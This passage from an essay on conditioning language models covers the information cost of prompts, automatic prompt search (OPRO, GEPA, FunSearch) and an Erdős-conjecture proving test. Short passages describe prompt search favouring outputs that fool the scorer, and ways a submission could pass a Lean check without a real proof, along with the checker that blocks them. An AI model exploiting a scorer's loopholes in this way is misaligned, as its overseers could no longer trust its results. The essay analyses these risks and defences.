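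People don't choose openings at random. The probability p(c) measures how often the model would produce the opening c, which has little to do with how hard c is for a person to think of. A random ten-digit number has one chance in ten billion of being a particular person's phone number, but anyone who knows the number can dial it. Similarly, a user can add the four words "written by an expert" without any new search, because the user already knows what they mean and pretraining has already connected them to the kind of work that experts produce.

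Millions of texts link experts to expert work, but none links an unsolved problem to its solution. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether training has linked a short description to the work the user wants, or at least to the skills that could produce it.

### Four places where selection happens

In the earlier proof example, making an excellent proof certain takes 10.7 bits. Naming an expert in the prompt supplies 6.4 of them, and drawing and checking about 20 samples supplies the other 4.3. Nobody had to search for the prompt, so its 6.4 bits came from selection that happened before the user wrote it.

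Human authors and institutions did much of that selection. A mathematician may abandon thirty approaches and publish the one that works, and a model trained on the published proof benefits from all thirty failures. Universities and journals then decide whose work gets which titles and prizes. In a comment on *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Marks pointed out that introducing a text as Nobel Prize-winning research gives the model implicit information about how good the research is, much as a recorded reward would. That information reflects the prize committee's judgment, including its mistakes.

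Developers also select for good outputs during training. They filter web pages, sometimes label them by quality at a small fraction of the cost of training, and reward good answers in post-training. This can make a plain request work as well as a carefully chosen condition, which is one reason expert personas now add so little.

The user makes the other two selections by choosing a prompt and choosing among samples. If the user copied the prompt from a colleague or a website, someone may have rejected hundreds of other versions that the user never sees.

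The user's own trials are easy to count, but nobody recorded how many drafts the people who wrote the training data threw away. A defender of the objection can therefore always attribute the success of a prompt that took few trials to find to earlier, uncounted work. That is probably correct, but a person who learns from a textbook also relies on such work. In practice, the question is how much selection the user still has to do, which may be very little for work of a kind that experts already produce.

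In the earlier calculation, naming an expert raised the probability of a one-in-a-billion result to at most one in ten million. Raising it to 5 per cent would take a further factor of 500,000, or about 19 bits, which must come from a more informative condition, more training or more samples.

### The best of a thousand prompts

Suppose a user writes N candidate prompts, scores the results of each and keeps the best prompt. The probability of any output x under that prompt can't exceed the sum of its probabilities under all N prompts, which is N times the average. Choosing among N prompts therefore makes any output at most N times as probable as it is on average across the candidates, a gain of at most log₂ N bits.

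Choosing among 1,000 prompts provides at most about 10 bits of optimization. If the prompts produce the breakthrough once in ten million samples on average, the best of them produces it at most once in ten thousand. Raising that to 5 per cent takes another factor of 500.

The search's gain is measured against the average candidate, which can differ greatly from the median one. If one prompt in 1,000 always works and the rest never do, the average success rate is one in 1,000 and the median is zero. The search gains the full 10 bits only in cases like this. If all the candidates work about equally well, choosing among them gains almost nothing.

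A search can gain more in total if it runs in rounds, using the scores from each round to write better prompts for the next. The limit still applies relative to the average of all prompts tested, but that average rises as the search goes on.

For very rare results, the harder problem is measuring which prompt is best. If one of 1,000 prompts succeeds once in ten thousand samples and the others succeed once in ten million, the user would need about 10,000 samples from each prompt to identify the better one. That is ten million samples in total, roughly as many as it would take to get a success without looking for a better prompt. The user would also identify the better prompt by seeing it solve the problem, and after that the prompt is of little use.

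Prompt search makes the most sense when the user can score easier problems, or partial progress, and expects the winning prompt to work on harder problems too. It also makes sense when there are many similar tasks. Testing 1,000 prompts on 100 questions each requires generating 100,000 answers, but afterwards each new question needs only one.

### Fixed conditions and tuned ones

Tuning a condition on the score can favor conditions that score well because of the score's mistakes, even if nobody intends this. That can't happen with a condition fixed in advance, because the score played no part in choosing it.

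Some of these mistakes are due to luck. Suppose a model answers 60 per cent of questions correctly with any of 1,000 prompts, and someone tests each prompt on 50 questions. If the errors are independent, the highest-scoring prompt will get about 81 per cent on average, but it will average only 60 per cent on new questions.

Testing the winning prompt on new questions reveals this kind of error, but not a mistake that the scorer makes every time. Suppose one candidate prompt in 1,000 leads the model to write wrong answers that the scorer rates as excellent. A prompt fixed in advance has a 0.1 per cent chance of being one of these, but a pool of 1,000 candidates has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one, and the search will tend to pick it. The same scorer will then rate the wrong answers to new questions as excellent too.

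Choosing among prompts loosens the limit on hidden harm in the same way. The expected harm from the best of N prompts can be up to N times that of an average candidate, just as it can when picking the best of N outputs.

### Searching for prompts automatically

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced OPRO, an early automatic method. A language model receives the 20 best instructions so far, their scores and three sample questions, then proposes new instructions. In the main experiments, it proposed eight at a time for 200 rounds, or up to 1,600 instructions. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the program scored each instruction on about 260 training questions, so a full search required up to about 420,000 answers.

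The experiment is a fairly direct test of conditioning because the instructions went at the start of the answer and the model that continued them, PaLM 2-L, was only pretrained. With no instruction, the model answered 34.0 per cent of the test questions correctly. The best-known human instruction, "Let's think step by step", raised this to 71.8 per cent. OPRO's best instruction, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", raised it to 80.2 per cent.

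The instruction also beat the human-written one on two other sets of maths problems, scoring 95.3 per cent against 85.7 on the first and 54.3 against 44.9 on the second. But on a varied set of reasoning tasks, the winning prompts often scored 5 to 20 per cent higher on the training questions than on new ones. The 80.2 per cent is probably slightly too high too, because Yang and colleagues reported whichever instruction did best on the test questions.

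When the optimizer proposed 50 instructions at once, none beat the starting instruction, "Let's solve the problem", which scored 60.8 per cent on the test. It did better when it worked in rounds and used the scores from earlier rounds. After about 40 proposals, it found "Let's do the math!", which scored 76.3 per cent.

Going from 60.8 to 80.2 per cent is a gain of only 0.4 bits, although choosing among 1,600 prompts could in principle gain more than 10. A model that already succeeds most of the time has little room to improve, so this experiment can't show whether prompt search would work for rare results.

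The results also show that an instruction's meaning is a poor predictor of its effect. "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5 per cent, while "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", which combines it with the best human instruction, scored 49.4 per cent. If a model treated its prompt only as evidence about who was writing, such similar phrases should have had similar effects. The easily written description that the reply relies on may therefore need some trial and error over its wording.

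#### A prompt from Star Trek

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts* (Battle and Gollapudi, 2024) compared automatic prompt search with 60 handwritten messages that combined phrases such as "You are an expert mathematician" and "This will be fun!" No phrase helped every model. The strangest automatic prompt told Llama2-70B to plot a course through turbulence and began the model's answer with "Captain's Log, Stardate".

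Battle and Gollapudi concluded that automatic prompts were better, but they averaged each prompt's score over two sets of questions, including the set used to find the automatic prompts. With the Star Trek prompt, the model correctly answered 66 per cent of the 50 questions used to find that prompt, but only 52 per cent of 50 others. With no message, it answered 60 per cent of those others correctly. The difference between 52 and 60 per cent is four questions, so it could be chance.

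The larger tests used 100 questions held out from the automatic search. The prompts in all of these tests also asked for step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | No message | Average of the 60 combinations | Automatic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 35% | 40% | 39% |
| Llama2-13B | 47% | 45% | 46% |
| Llama2-70B | 63% | 66% | 60% |

On these questions, the automatic prompts did no better than an average handwritten one, so the eccentric prompts are weak evidence that the best conditions are ones nobody would think of.

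Each model in these tests had to improve its own prompt, and Mistral-7B struggled with fewer than 100 questions. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) ran OPRO for 100 rounds with Llama 2 models and Gemini Pro. Its subtitle, "The Limitations of Small-Scale LLMs as Optimizers", refers to the same weakness.

#### Learning from written feedback

As feedback, OPRO gives its optimizer only each prompt's score. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) also provides information about why each prompt scored as it did. The program runs a prompt on a few training questions, then gives a language model the full record of each attempt, including any error messages, and has it revise the prompt. If the revision does better on the same questions, the program tests it on a separate validation set.

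The program keeps every prompt that has the top score on at least one validation question, unless another prompt makes it redundant. It then picks one of these at random to revise, favouring those that lead on more questions. On four tasks, this raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points from always revising the prompt with the best average.

Agrawal and colleagues tested the final prompts on questions not used in the search. Over six tasks, Qwen3 8B's average score rose from 45.2 to 54.9 per cent. GEPA's search used between 1,839 and 7,051 attempts per task, most of them to compare candidates. Reinforcement learning with 24,000 attempts per task reached an average of 48.9 per cent. It did better than GEPA on one task, a set of competition maths problems, scoring 38 per cent against 32. Reinforcement learning projects often use far more attempts, up to hundreds of thousands,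 so the comparison is mainly evidence about small numbers of attempts.

GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score from 53.0 to 65.2 per cent. Prompts that GEPA had developed for Qwen3 8B raised it to 62.0 per cent, so most of the gain didn't depend on optimizing the prompts for GPT-4.1 Mini.

The starting prompts were very short, however, and a person who knew the task could have improved on them. One was only an instruction to produce a search query from a question and a summary. GEPA replaced this with a page of advice, which included writing the query to find documents the first search had missed. For example, if the summary covers only one parish, the query could look for the population of the whole region.

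Such a prompt implies a better author and also gives the model information about the task, which the search extracted from training questions. In this sense, the objection that the work has moved into the prompt is right, but the search took only a few thousand attempts and people can reuse the prompt indefinitely.

In a smaller experiment, a single prompt kept most of the gain from a search. GPT-4o had to write programs for a specialised AMD chip. With up to ten rounds of revision each, its programs used an average of 4.25 per cent of the chip's capacity for one kind of parallel calculation. A GEPA search on the same tasks raised the average to 30.5 per cent. When one prompt from that search was reused for every task, the average was 26.9 per cent. The feedback could include passages from technical manuals, so some of the gain may have come from facts that the model lacked or wouldn't otherwise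 have used. Agrawal and colleagues call these results early, and they didn't test the prompt on new programs.

### Changing the condition during the search

FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind, goes further by writing a new prompt for every sample. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) used it on problems whose solutions are hard to find but quick for a computer to score.

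One of these is the cap set problem, which is to choose as many points as possible from a grid without any three lying on a line. The grid has three positions in each dimension, and its lines wrap around at the edges. FunSearch looks for a short program that decides which points to add first. Its prompt contains two earlier programs in order of score, numbered as versions 0 and 1, followed by the first line of version 2. The model, a code-writing version of PaLM 2, writes the rest of version 2.

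FunSearch uses a form of success conditioning to search for better programs. It prompts a language model with earlier programs, labeled version 0 and version 1 in order of increasing score, and the model writes version 2. Since version 1 is better than version 0, the natural continuation is a version 2 that is better still. Another program then runs version 2, scores it and stores it for use in later prompts. FunSearch maintains several separate populations of programs and periodically replaces the worst half of the populations with copies of good programs from the others, so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too early.

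In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, larger than any known before. Only 4 of 140 runs found the set, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues report using around a million samples to get their results.

The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* tests which parts of the system matter, using a related problem where the goal was to find an object of a known maximum size. The full system found it in two of five runs, after generating about two million programs. Plain best-of-n, which draws programs only from the first prompt and keeps the best, failed in all five runs. With one earlier program in the prompt instead of two, the system succeeded in one of five runs.

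The researchers also tested a version that changed programs at random instead of using the language model. It stopped improving well short of the goal, even after more than 50 million programs. The programming knowledge the model gained in training therefore helped far more than trying 25 times as many candidates, which supports the reply. But the model still needed a search of about two million scored attempts, as we would expect if the objection were right.

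People also contributed to the selection by writing the surrounding program and leaving only the crucial function for the model to fill in. No run succeeded without this framework. After reading a discovered program, they noticed a symmetry and restricted later searches to symmetrical solutions, which led to larger results. The supplement estimates that repeating one of the two-million-program experiments with an open model would cost $800 to $1,400. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, applies the same kind of loop to larger programs.

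### The cost of solving open problems

Newer models can attempt open problems without a special search program around them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures progress in AI, reports a test of this kind in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The test used 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all still open in August 2026. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

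Five models had one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. The Astra run cost about $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution.

Epoch AI made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the setup. Across all attempts, the model solved five of the conjectures at least once.

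| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) also reports that the model completed 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures and solved none of them.

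The successes are very unevenly spread. Every attempt at problems 74 and 126 worked, so nobody had to choose among attempts. For most of the others, all two to five attempts failed. Repetition helped mainly with the three problems where some attempts worked and others didn't. An older model, GPT-5, seems to have had a similar limit on FrontierMath, a set of hard maths problems with known answers. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* concluded from 32 runs that GPT-5 would not solve many more problems if given another 100 chances. Newer models have since passed that limit.

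Each attempt in the Erdős test is a long search, though. Astra spent between 5 and 19 hours on each attempt at problem 74, with tools for calculating and for checking its work. A six-out-of-six record therefore doesn't mean that the model would write the solution in one pass, and we can't tell from the costs how many ideas it tried and dropped.

Writing the proof in Lean adds to the cost and can take far more work than finding the argument. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, its proof was 18 pages, but the later Lean version had 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on.

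In return, Lean makes the score very hard to exploit. Adamczewski and Bloom list ways a submission might otherwise pass without a real proof, such as proving a similar-looking statement or changing a definition so that the conjecture becomes trivially true. Their checker compares every definition with a trusted copy and replays the whole proof. This matters because a search costing thousands of dollars would have many chances to find a loophole.

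The results provide little evidence about conditioning. All five models worked under the same conditions in the scored run, so the difference between Astra and the others came from the models. Nobody systematically compared prompts, such as ones that named an expert or stated that a proof existed. The additional attempts varied the setup, but its effect can't be separated from that of a larger budget or simple repetition. On a separate set of open conjectures, earlier researchers found that access to mathematical papers and a more elaborate agent made no difference compared with a simple agent.

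Adamczewski and Bloom cite a 2026 lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, who complained that developers announce their successes but not their failures, often don't disclose the number of attempts or the cost, and rarely publish the prompts. A skilled mathematician may also have guided the model towards the answer. Without these details, an outsider can't tell whether a solution came from a good prompt, thousands of samples or a person's insight.

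By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI. To use them as evidence about conditioning, we would need to know how many problems OpenAI's model attempted, how many times it tried each one, and with what prompts.

The problems were also selected. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, picked the 68 from 652 that were still open, looking for the most interesting and difficult ones. Every attempt therefore started from an exact statement that a person had already judged worth proving. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the statements of crucial lemmas (intermediate results) is often much harder than proving them. In research that depends on discovering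 such statements, writing the condition may therefore be most of the work.
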